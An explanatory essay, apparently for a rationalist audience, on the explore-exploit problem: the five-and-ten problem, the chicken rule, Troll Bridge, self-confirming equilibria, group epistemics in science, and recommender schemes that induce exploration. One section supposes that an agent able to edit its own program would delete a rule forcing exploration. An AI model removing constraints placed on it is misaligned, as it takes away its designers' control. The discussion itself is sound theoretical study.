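In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants money chooses between $5 and $10, and can wrongly conclude that it should take the $5. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version of the reasoning. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It always takes the larger amount, so it infers that $5 must be more than $10 and that it should therefore take the $5.

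Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on proof can reach the same result without making an invalid step. Their agent knows its own program and that it will receive whatever amount it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the $5. If it finds none in the time it has, it takes the $10.

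In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take $10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take $10, I get a million". Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent will find a proof of this kind if it searches long enough. Because 5 is more than 0, it will take the $5.
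3. S is then true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, and the part about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this itself by studying its own program.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So the agent can prove S. Given enough time, it will do so and take the $5.

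Everything the agent has proved is true, including that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5 because it believes the statement. More time to think doesn't help, since an agent with too little time to find the proof takes the $10. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help either. A bet on what the $10 would bring is called off whenever the agent takes the $5, so someone who bet every day that it would bring nothing would never lose.

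The agent may seem contrived, since it takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for the shortest proofs about each action and then takes the better action. It takes the $10 here because it can easily prove that doing so brings $10. But an empty proof can also be short, and it stays short as the situation gets more complicated, while the sensible proof gets longer. In a complicated enough situation, the agent finds the empty proof first.

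Giving the agent a little doubt about what it will do is not enough either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is above zero, so the agent has a definite belief about what would happen if it did. But it believes that if it went right, it would be insane and many other bad things would follow. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

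### Two repairs

The first repair is for agents that rely on proof. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov proposed this "chicken rule", and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies it to an agent with an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement has a proof of any length. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what its earlier self would have committed it to do.)

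If the agent could prove "I won't take the $10", it would take the $10, and the proven statement would be false. So if its logic is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it can't prove this. It also can't prove that taking the $10 brings $0. It can prove from the payment rule that taking the $10 brings $10, and the two results together would prove that it doesn't take the $10. The only amount it can prove for the $10 is therefore $10, so it takes the $10. With sound logic, the rule that makes the agent take an action it has proved it won't take never applies, so it never makes the agent do anything strange.

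The second repair, for agents that use probabilities, is to take any action the agent is nearly sure it won't take, or to take every action at random with some small probability ε. *Troll Bridge*, a post about a problem for both repairs, describes random exploration as the last in a series of small changes to the chicken rule. The changes replace proof that the agent won't take an action with a credence of 0 that it will, then with a credence below ε, and finally with a random trial of probability ε.

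Forced exploration makes sure that the agent eventually tries the best option, and it also gives the agent some basis for its beliefs about the options it usually avoids. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that it wasn't about to explore, it could treat ordinary rounds as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring.

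Beliefs about rare actions are still likely to be poor. *Musings on Exploration*, a post that argues against exploration steps, cites a theorem on how estimation errors grow when an agent divides by a small probability. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the agent overestimates by 0.0002 the probability that it will take the action and succeed.

| How often the agent takes the action | True probability of taking it and succeeding | Agent's estimate | Implied success rate |
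|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all rounds | 0.25 | 0.2502 | 0.5004 |
| One round in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.7 |

The same tiny error is harmless in the first case but makes the estimate almost useless in the second. An agent that explores once in 1,000 rounds also needs about 10,000 rounds to see ten results from exploring. If it explores more often, its estimates improve, but it more often takes options it thinks are worse.

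An agent can explore often and still be misled, because exploration shows it only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the agent steals only in rare random trials, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may excuse it as a one-off, so the agent will learn that stealing benefits it. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see that in its program and be much less likely to trust it.

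### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can stay on its side of a river and get 0.5, or cross a bridge and get 1. But if the agent crosses in order to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. We assume the agent faces the same choice every round.

Suppose the agent crosses at random in 1% of rounds and otherwise chooses the action with the better record. If it starts out expecting less than 0.5 from crossing, it will cross only in the random rounds and get 0 each time. It will average 0.495 per round and conclude that crossing is worthless, so exploration will have confirmed the bad starting belief it was supposed to correct. If the agent starts out expecting much more than 0.5, it will usually cross by choice, get 1 in 99% of rounds, and keep crossing, for an average of 0.99.

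A troll can also punish an agent that explores for the value of information. Suppose the three payoffs are the same as in the running example, and the troll blows up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the option the agent expects to pay most that round. A planner with a credence of 0.3 that crossing pays 1 will cross to find out, get 0, and stay home from then on, for a total of 4.5. An agent with a credence of 0.8 will cross because it expects more from crossing this round, and it will get 1 every time, for a total of 10.

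An agent with a credence of 0.3 would therefore do better if it first raised that credence without evidence, because this troll reads the agent's beliefs and rewards confidence. A different troll could blow up the bridge whenever an agent crossed with more confidence than its evidence supported, and the inflated belief would then do harm. So changing a belief can help an agent when outcomes depend directly on its beliefs. This gives no reason to inflate beliefs about a drug or a slot machine, whose results don't depend on anyone's credence.

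The *Troll Bridge* post, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, is mainly about agents that reason about their own programs. Consider one that crosses if its credence in crossing ever falls to 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first clause. The agent can argue as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing brings 0.
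2. I then expect 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying. If I cross anyway, it can only be because of the first clause.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so crossing does bring 0.
4. So if I can prove that crossing brings 0, then crossing brings 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing brings 0.

The agent becomes certain that crossing is bad, so it stays without weighing the risk. In the post's version, staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, yet the agent refuses to cross even if an explosion would lose it only 0.000001. A learning agent of this kind may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. An ordinary learning program that never reasons about itself doesn't have this problem, and will keep crossing if its starting estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

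A commenter on the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because anyone who knew its program and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion. The post's author compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens and that a poor player would spoil the rest of the attack, so the sacrifice must be a mistake. After some debate, the author agreed that a surprising move can be good evidence of later mistakes. But it makes no sense to call a move foolish only because it would lead to later mistakes, and to expect those mistakes only because the move is foolish.

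### Is the problem fair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test, because someone could design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. For example, a troll could target agents that try neglected actions at a slowly falling rate, or agents that add a bonus for information. People might fail too, if the troll blew up the bridge whenever someone crossed just to see what would happen. Randomized trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, and the troll punishes the act of randomizing. The post concludes that we shouldn't expect any method to do well in such an environment.

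The post's author first thought Thompson sampling was an exception, because a sampler has only one way of choosing. A commenter objected that the sampler still randomizes. The author then agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the sampler's highest-ranked action.

The charge of unfairness is convincing when the agent only learns from experience, since all its evidence is bad. It is less convincing when the agent stops after many crossings in which the troll did nothing, because that agent gave up a reliable payoff over an argument about its own program.

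### Would an agent keep its exploration step?

*Musings on Exploration* raises two other objections to exploration steps. The first is that an agent that tries everything will eventually do irreversible harm, such as launching its nuclear weapons or overwriting its own program with random bits. The second is that an agent that could edit its program would remove the step. In the running example, an agent with a credence of 0.05 expects to lose 0.225 from a forced try, so it expects to gain by deleting the rule that forces it. The post proposes that agents explore only when they expect the information to be worth what they lose by exploring, and that a human make the early choices when an action might be a trap.

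One commenter replied that an agent would keep the step if it understood what the step was for. This is a good reply for the chicken rule, which does no harm if the agent's logic is sound. To decide whether to delete the rule, the agent has to compare keeping it with deleting it, and without the rule it may have no sensible beliefs about the option it won't choose.

Another commenter suggested that an agent with a very large brain could simulate a slightly smaller agent in the five-and-ten problem and see what that agent gets when it explores. Each agent would still have some chance of exploring with disastrous results, but few would do so. The post's author replied that an agent using the standard method explores infinitely often, so being able to learn from others wouldn't make it explore any less.

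The two sides are describing different agents. Each of AIXI's hypotheses specifies how the world would respond to any action, so AIXI always has definite beliefs about actions it never takes. These beliefs may be terrible, as the dogmatic prior shows, but AIXI can use them to calculate that a random step would lower its expected reward, and it would prefer to remove the step. An agent that treats its own choice as one more fact to predict may have no such beliefs until something makes the alternatives possible.

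*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that can edit themselves keep their properties over time. Earlier research on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard ran into obstacles from Löb's theorem, so the paper sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility instead. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* notes that Löb's theorem no longer applies if "has a proof" becomes "has a probability of at least 0.95". That might change which exploration steps an agent would keep. But using probabilities alone isn't enough, since the agent that refuses to cross the bridge also uses them. It goes wrong because it is certain of whatever it can prove.

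### Exploration that never happens

An agent sometimes decides to explore but never gets the chance. Suppose a driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and offers a lift in return for a fare, due when they reach town. The driver can predict perfectly whether the traveler will pay, and leaves behind anyone who won't. The situation repeats every day. Paying the fare lowers the traveler's utility by 1, and a day in the desert lowers it by 100.

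After paying for a while, the traveler decides to try not paying the next time it is in town, to see what happens. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. The traveler hasn't carried out its experiment, so it still has the same plan the next day, and the driver leaves it behind again. The traveler loses 100 a day because of an experiment it will never perform. This is known as stuck exploration.

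The traveler can avoid staying stuck in the desert by tying its experiments to the date instead of to its next arrival. If it randomly picks 1% of days for not paying, it spends only those days in the desert and loses an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 a day. But it still never experiences refusing to pay in town, because it gets there only on days when it will pay. An agent that takes its own choices as evidence could notice the pattern and work out that the driver is predicting it. AIXI would have more trouble, because it models its actions as inputs to a world that is otherwise separate from it.

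### False beliefs that last in games

In games, what a player doesn't know about an untaken action is often how another player would respond. Suppose a buyer can get a sure 0.5 from a familiar shop or order from a new seller. An order is worth 1 to the buyer if the seller delivers and 0 if the seller cheats. The seller would always deliver, because delivering earns more than cheating. But the buyer's credence that the seller would deliver is only 0.05, so the buyer never orders. The buyer never sees evidence against this belief, because the seller never gets an order to fill.

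The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes but may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best given what the others would actually do. The buyer's choice does not meet this condition, because ordering would be worth 1.

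Trembling-hand equilibrium, which Hájek discusses, is game theory's version of random exploration. Every player has a tiny probability of making each possible move by accident. The buyer would sometimes order by mistake, so the seller's response would matter. As with the cosmic ray, this works only if others respond to an accidental move as they would to a deliberate one.

Patience makes false beliefs less likely to last. If one order is enough to show what the seller does, the buyer faces the same problem as the agent in the running example. At a credence of 0.05, the buyer never orders if the discount factor is 0.9, but orders and discovers the mistake if it is 0.95. In another 1993 paper, Fudenberg and Levine proved more generally that if players live long and are very patient, their behavior settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

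Even a patient player can't find a truth that isn't among the hypotheses they consider. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, study a worker in this position, who sees only the results of the action they choose. They use a broader concept called Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the worker's beliefs fit the observed results as well as any of their hypotheses can, and their actions are best given those beliefs. Li and Oikonomou prove that if the worker has only two actions and always takes the one that seems best for the current round, then under mild conditions the share of rounds spent on each action settles at such an equilibrium. With three or more actions, the shares may never settle.

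## Whether a group needs members who believe different things

Suppose *n* agents all face the running example, each with a credence of 0.05 that the new option is good. It is good for all of them or for none, they all see the result when any of them tries it, and each agent cares only about its own payoff.

If one member tries the new option, that member's expected total falls by 0.225, just as it would for an agent alone. Every other member takes the familiar option this round and switches in the next if the news is good, which raises their expected totals from 5 to 5.225. The change for the whole group is

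−0.225 + 0.225 × (*n* − 1) = 0.225*n* − 0.45.

This is zero for two members and positive for any larger group. Ten members together gain 1.8. Yet nobody will try the option, because any member whose credence is below 1/11 expects to lose by trying it. By the same calculation, one try benefits a group of *n* members whenever their credence is above 1/(9*n* + 2). For a hundred members that threshold is 1/902, so they may leave untried an option that is well worth trying for the group.

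### Exploration as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep others from using it. The result of a shared trial is a public good, and people tend to produce too little of such goods because each would rather leave the work to others.

This can delay a trial even when every member would make it alone. Take two members with a credence of 0.3. Trying the option is worth 6.15 to whoever does it, but a member who lets the other go first expects 6.35. If neither tries it, each gets 0.5 this round and faces the same choice in the next, where trying is again worth 6.15. Waiting is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.15, or 6.035. If both reason in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which each tries the option with the probability *q* that makes trying and waiting equally good:

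6.35*q* + 6.035(1 − *q*) = 6.15.

This gives a *q* of about 0.37 per round, so there is a 40% chance that neither tries the option in the first round.

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, put people in a situation like this, where each person could learn from the others' results. The participants' behavior was consistent with strategic free-riding. They also switched options more often than the theory predicted, and some became what Hoelzemann and Klein call lonely pioneers.

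For a single agent, inflating a credence brought no benefit unless the outcome depended on the belief itself. In a group, however, members can benefit from one another's mistakes. A member who wrongly has a credence of 0.2 in the new option will try it, and the others will learn the result without trying it themselves.

### One skeptic among a hundred

In the 2010 post *individual vs group epistemic rationality*, Wei Dai argued that a group may do better if its members' confidence is spread out around the rational level. People who are overconfident in a new idea will be keen to work out its applications, and people who are too skeptical will work harder to find its flaws.

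Dai's example has 100 ideally rational agents who have no cheap way to collect taxes or enforce contracts. Each has a credence of 0.99 that some idea is true. If the idea is flawed, one agent can find the flaw at an expected cost of $1, and knowing the flaw would be worth $10 to each agent. A check is worth 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 to the group, but only 0.01 × $10 = $0.10 to the agent who pays for it, so no one checks. An agent whose credence was irrationally low, at 0.8, would expect a check to be worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, and would do it.

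The commenter wedrifid answered with the principle quoted at the start, that a rational agent can take any action that a flawed belief leads an irrational agent to take. Individuals could act as if they had different levels of confidence while all keeping the correct credence. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, because Dai had forbidden the rational group to coordinate and then let the other group get the same result by mistake.

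Commenters proposed two ways to choose a checker. In the first, every agent rolls a many-sided die and checks if it lands on one. With a hundred-sided die, there is a 37% chance that no one checks, and sometimes several agents do. The group's expected net gain is about $5.34, compared with $9 if exactly one agent checks. Raising each agent's chance of checking to about one in 43 increases the expected gain to $6.72. The second proposal was a rotation, which assigns each new task to the next agent in line, so exactly one agent checks and the group gains the full $9.

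Neither proposal makes checking profitable for the agent who has to do it. One participant objected that a rotation needs coordination, and another replied that the die does too, because an agent has reason to accept the risk of being picked only if the others accept it. But coordination doesn't have to involve taxes or courts. Across a hundred such tasks, each agent in the rotation pays $1 and expects to gain $10. If the others would stop taking their turns once someone skipped one, a patient agent would do its share.

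The skeptic is also a poor substitute for coordination. In a group of five, a check would be worth only $0.50 to the group, but the agent at 0.8 would still spend $1 on it. If ten of the hundred agents were equally skeptical, all ten might pay for the same check. The mistaken credence happens to suit one group size and one number of skeptics, while a rule based on the check's value to everyone could adjust to both.

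Some commenters noted that even selfish agents with identical beliefs may try different approaches. If few people are looking for flaws in an idea, the reward for finding one is higher, even though nobody's confidence in the idea has changed. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) reports that Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens used models to argue that credit can divide scientists among approaches in this way. Suppose ten scientists agree that theory A has a 0.8 chance of being right and theory B a 0.2 chance, and those who worked on the right theory split a prize of 1 equally. If eight work on A and two on B, each expects 0.1, and anyone who switched would expect less.

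Dai also made an argument that applies to people but not to ideal agents. People judge the strength of an argument partly by whether they already accept its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. So 20 people who are all 99.9% sure of an idea may overlook a flaw that a doubter would spot, even if someone pays them to look. wedrifid's principle doesn't help here, because these people can't choose to search as well as a skeptic.

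Real skeptics may not be the only remedy. One commenter who doesn't believe in homeopathy said he could still see that many arguments against it were bad. Others suggested appointing devil's advocates, or dividing scientific work as courts do, with one side assigned to attack and another to defend. Whether people assigned to look for flaws look as hard as people with real doubts is an empirical question.

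### Galef and Nielsen on innovation

The writer Julia Galef and the physicist Michael Nielsen had a similar disagreement in 2017 about whether inventors and scientists need false confidence, though both wanted more people to try ideas that sound crazy.

Galef, in *Does irrationality fuel innovation?*, argued that overconfidence usually hinders innovation. People who laugh at a plan to build cities at sea are overconfident too, since they are too sure it will fail. Someone with more accurate beliefs will remember that brilliant ideas often look foolish at first, and may decide that even a small chance of success makes the plan worth trying. Galef knew people working to prevent global catastrophes who thought their own projects would probably fail but were motivated by the expected value.

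Nielsen meant a different kind of overconfidence. In *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?*, he pointed out that being too sure of what most people believe is very different from being too sure of an idea that few people hold. In his experience, colleagues who pursue their own strange ideas are often sympathetic to other people's.

Nielsen's examples are physicists. Richard Feynman told himself that his competitors were on the wrong track and he was on the right one. He later gave up his original idea and adopted some of theirs, but said that the illusion had kept him working until he found something. Joseph Weber wrongly believed for decades that his instruments could detect gravitational waves. The leaders of LIGO, which eventually detected them, have repeatedly credited his work as a major stimulus. Nielsen describes creative people as building a "cocoon" of stories around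 a fragile idea to protect it from their own doubts, possibly for years.

Galef suggested suspending disbelief for a while instead. The mathematician Spencer Greenberg throws himself into a project as if he were certain of it, but stops now and then to judge whether it is worth continuing. Galef wasn't sure that this counts as overconfidence, since people respond to films in much the same way without believing them. She conceded that suspending disbelief might work for only a few people. If most innovators had to choose between overconfidence and doing nothing, she would accept that innovation needs some irrationality.

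Their disagreement is therefore mostly about psychology. Feynman and Weber are weak evidence for Nielsen's side, because we hear about stubborn people whose mistakes proved useful and rarely about those who spent 20 years on an idea that helped no one. Weber's attempt also benefited others, who could learn from it without sharing his belief. Nielsen himself mentions one drawback for the group, which is that the experts who advise research funders may be doing so from inside their own cocoons.

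### Scientists who test only what they believe in

Philosophers have studied the same question with computer simulations. In the best-known model, which Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and extended in 2010, a group of doctors can prescribe an old drug that works half the time or a new one whose success rate they do not know. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug he or she thinks is better, then updates that belief using his or her own results and those of connected colleagues.

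These doctors choose greedily, so as a group they can make the same mistake as a single greedy agent. If a run of bad luck convinces all of them that the new drug is worse, nobody prescribes it and no further evidence about it comes in. Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw only two neighbors' results. The ring took longer to agree but was more likely to end up with the better drug. Misleading results reached only a few doctors at a time, so the others kept prescribing the new drug long enough for further results to correct the error.

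Stubbornness had a similar effect. Doctors who started with firmer beliefs took longer to give up on the new drug, so the group collected more evidence. But when the doctors were stubborn and also saw few results, they could disagree indefinitely. Zollman concluded that a group needs transient diversity, meaning differences in belief that last long enough for the group to test the alternatives and then disappear.

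Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other numbers and found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 doctors and the original rate of 0.501, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds, while the ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

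Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups needed some transient diversity in all the models they examined. They think there are better ways to get it than hiding results, such as having scientists who keep testing both theories or requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory.

Zollman's historical example has also come into question. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, but for decades researchers had blamed acid. On the usual account, they dropped the bacterial theory because of a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who used a stain that doesn't show the bacterium well. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory.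 The case can still illustrate a field that stopped exploring too soon, but it no longer shows that one widely read result was to blame or that the researchers would have done better by communicating less.

Disagreement also has drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor note that the things that help simulated groups reach the right answer generally also slow them down. In medicine, this delay harms patients, because a doctor who still favors a worse treatment keeps prescribing it. Some sources of diversity are also objectionable in themselves. In one of the models they review, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalized one. The marginalized group then forms more accurate beliefs than it would in a fair community, because it sees everyone's data and the dominant group keeps testing a wider range of theories.

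### Exploring without disagreeing

In Zollman's model, a scientist's beliefs determine which theory he or she tests, so the group can test different theories only if its members believe different things. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulate scientists who usually test the theory with the better record but, whatever they believe, test the other with a small probability ε.

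One option always yields 0. The other yields 1 on average, but its results vary so much that it often looks worse. In groups of eight, a ring does better than a fully connected group when the scientists rarely explore (for example, when ε is 0.05). When ε is 0.35, the fully connected group does better, so scientists who explore this often on their own don't need to have their connections limited.

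Scientists may not explore enough, however. Each of them learns from everyone's trials but bears the losses only from their own, so the best rate of exploration for an individual is lower than the best rate for the group. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves can be too conservative, and that institutions could sometimes help by encouraging risky and unpopular research. Such encouragement changes what scientists gain from exploring without changing their credences.

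*The Mix Matters*, a more recent paper by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, uses a model to test directly whether differing beliefs benefit a group. The model varies how scientists respond to disagreement separately from how they choose what to test. Steadfast scientists update on everyone's data but ignore everyone's opinions. Conciliatory scientists also adopt the average of the group's credences after each round. Groups of 3 to 12 scientists chose between two options with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500 for 10,000 rounds, and the simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

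When scientists tested only the option they thought better, the steadfast groups found the right answer significantly more often. The conciliatory scientists always agreed, so they all tested the same option and could all be misled at once. But when each scientist tried the other option once in 200 choices, the two kinds of group did equally well. For most group sizes neither kind succeeded every time, so the problem was still hard enough for a difference to show.

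The result was less clear-cut when scientists explored through inertia, staying with an option until its rival had looked better for a set number of rounds. With a delay of 10 rounds, steadfast groups still did better. With a delay of 50, the gap was smaller. Steadfast groups of ten succeeded in 95.7% of runs, and conciliatory groups of ten in 93.1%. Inertia keeps scientists on different options for a while, but unlike random trials, it can't bring back an option that everyone has dropped.

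These simulations leave out most of what real scientists do, so the exact percentages matter little. The comparison is still the best evidence because it varies beliefs and actions separately. Groups need members who do different things for a while. Different beliefs are one way to get this, and they matter most when people refuse to test anything they don't favor. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* also describes the useful diversity as a diversity of solutions, and lists inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks among the ways to preserve it.

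### Good methods for a group and for a person

If different members should do different things, some may have to follow methods that would be foolish for a person working alone. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks studied this possibility mathematically in *The Independence Thesis*. The thesis in their title is that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and irrational individuals can form rational ones.

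Their model is a bandit problem played by a network of scientists. A method is any rule for choosing what a scientist tries next, based on the results that the scientist and their neighbors have seen. They define four standards of success for individuals and groups, and prove that the thesis is true for some comparisons of these standards and false for others. Two of their theorems suggest that a good plan for a community can permit, or even require, every member to use a method that would be irrational for a scientist working alone.

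Suppose two doctors agree that one will test only drug A and the other only drug B for a year, after which both will prescribe whichever did better. A doctor who followed either half of this plan alone would never learn about the other drug, but together they learn about both, and they can have the same credences throughout. A commenter on Dai's post suggested the same approach for larger groups, in which each member would watch a few assigned unlikely theories and report any that became more plausible.

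These doctors use bad methods if we judge each by how well they would do alone, but they are perfectly rational if we judge each by whether they do what is best given what the other will do. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge similar caution about real cases in which irrational members are said to make a group rational. Their main example is the information cascade, which they think is better understood as a problem of cooperation.

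### Herds and overconfident entrepreneurs

In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. Suppose one of two restaurants is better, each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and someone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint. The first two people choose A. If the third person's hint favors B, it cancels one of the earlier hints, which leaves a probability of 0.6 that A is better. So the third person should choose A whatever their hint, and so should everyone after them. These later choices reveal nothing about people's hints, so the group never learns from more than a few hints, and about 31% of such cascades settle on the worse restaurant.

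Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, used this kind of model to explain why overconfidence persists. Someone who trusts their own hint too much will ignore the herd and choose B. This lowers their chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.4, but it reveals their hint to everyone behind them. In the model, overconfident people make more mistakes and die out faster, but groups that include some of them make better decisions. The best proportion of overconfident people depends on the size of the group, how accurate private hints are and how overconfident these people are.

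This is a real social benefit of false belief that doesn't rely on any quirk of motivation, but it does require that people have no way to share their hints except through their choices. If the third person could say "my hint favored B, but I'm choosing A", the group would get the information and nobody would need to eat at the worse restaurant. They could also hold accurate beliefs and deliberately choose B to help those who come later, which would be cooperation on Rich and Liu's view.

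Incentives can also give people who share a belief a reason to choose differently. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, study a sequence of people who share a public belief, can buy private information before choosing, and get a premium for choosing the less popular action. An example is a financial analyst who gains by standing out from the others.

Information is worth most to someone who is otherwise indifferent between two actions, because almost any news could then tip the decision. Let *z* be the popularity of an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *k* be the strength of the premium. The analyst will choose the action if their credence that it is correct is at least

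1/2 + *k*(*z* − 1/2).

If everyone has a credence of 0.8 in the action, an analyst without a premium will recommend it, and weak evidence is worth little. With *k* = 1 and a popularity of 0.8, the cutoff is also 0.8, so the analyst is indifferent and may pay for new research. Ivanik and Lukyanov show that when popularity adjusts gradually and information is cheap enough, a strong enough premium leads the group to the truth with probability 1, even if all its members start with the same belief.

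The premium can also go wrong. If popularity depends too heavily on the latest choice, people may alternate between the two actions forever without gaining any information. If the premium is too strong, they may know which action is better and still choose the other. So an observer can't tell whether the group is learning just from seeing people choose differently.

Opposed interests can have the same effect. Klein and Rady (2008), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, consider two firms looking for a treatment. One assumes that a virus causes the disease, and the other assumes that a bacterium does. Exactly one project can succeed. The firms see each other's results and always agree on the probabilities, so if both give the first project a credence of 0.05, they give the second 0.95. At least one project therefore always has a credence of 0.5 or more, and its owner has good reason to continue.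 Klein and Rady prove that the firms will eventually learn the truth if success pays enough compared with the safe alternative. But when the same project would be good for both firms, they can both become pessimistic and stop.

### Getting people to explore by controlling what they know

A website that recommends restaurants or routes has many users who each choose once and want the best result for themselves. The site's operator would like a few of them to try unfamiliar options for the benefit of the rest. The operator can't order them to, but knows what earlier users found and can decide how much of that to reveal.

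In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) worked out the best way for a recommender to use this advantage. Suppose the payoff of option 1 is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and that of option 2 anything from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first user takes option 1 and the recommender sees the payoff. If the recommender published it, the second user would try option 2 only if the payoff was below 0, which happens one time in six.

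Now suppose the site recommends option 2 whenever the first payoff was below 1, and gives no other information. A user who gets this recommendation can infer only that option 1 pays between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. Option 2 has the same expected payoff, so the user is willing to try it. The site makes this recommendation one time in three, which makes the group twice as likely to learn early what option 2 pays.

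The running example needs a slightly different scheme, because everyone already knows that the familiar option pays 0.5. Suppose 20 users will each choose once, and nobody knows their place in the order. Their credence in the new option is 0.05. The site announces that it will recommend the new option to the first user, and to later users only if the first one's result was good. A user who gets the recommendation may be the first, or may be one of those who benefit from a success. The probability that the option is good, given the recommendation, is

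(20 × 0.05) / (0.95 + 20 × 0.05) = 0.51.

This is above 0.5, so the user follows the recommendation. With 18 users it would be below 0.5, and the scheme would fail.

The scheme works only if the trial is good for the group. The first user expects to lose 0.45, and each of the 19 others expects to gain 0.025, so their total gain of 0.475 exceeds the first user's loss. Someone who doesn't know their place in the order has an equal chance of being any of the 20, so what is best for the group is also best for them. If users know their places, the scheme fails because the first user would refuse. The second would then know that nobody had tried the option and would also refuse, as would everyone after them.

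Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extended this approach to options whose payoffs vary from one try to the next. The recommender hides a few exploratory recommendations among many ordinary ones, so that each user thinks the recommendation they receive is probably in their own interest. The paper shows that a recommender can adapt almost any bandit method in this way without much loss in the long run, provided users' starting beliefs meet certain conditions.

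In these schemes, exploration depends on a change of belief. The first of the 20 users tries the new option because their credence that it is good has risen from 0.05 to 0.51, although nobody has yet learned anything about it. The user hasn't made a mistake, since over many such groups, just over half of the people who got the recommendation would find that the option was good. But the site knows that this user is first, and by its credence the trial is a bad choice for them, so a user who knew as much as the site would refuse.

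A payment would get the same trial without this concealment. The first user needs 0.45 to make up for the expected loss, and the later users' expected gains more than cover it. The forward-looking members at the start of the section would need only 0.225, which two other members could pay between them out of the 0.45 they expect to gain. Payments can be hard to arrange, and they may attract people who want the money and don't report their results honestly. The group could also share the rewards of success. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) finds that a contract for sharing credit can offset free-riding, but it changes everyone's incentives in the same way and so suits groups whose members are alike.

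A user who takes the payment still has a credence of 0.05 that the new option is good, and so would pay at most 0.05 for a ticket worth 1 if the option turned out to be good. The user who followed the website's recommendation would pay up to 0.51.

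## Whether people and language models act on what they believe

A single exploratory choice is weak evidence of belief, so experiments on exploration need a separate measure of belief, such as the price of a ticket on the new option.

### Varying how many choices remain

One solution is to hold the evidence fixed and vary how useful more of it would be. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had people play games in which they chose between two options either once or six times. When only one choice is left, the immediate and whole-plan rankings are the same, but someone with six choices may gain by starting with the option they know less about.

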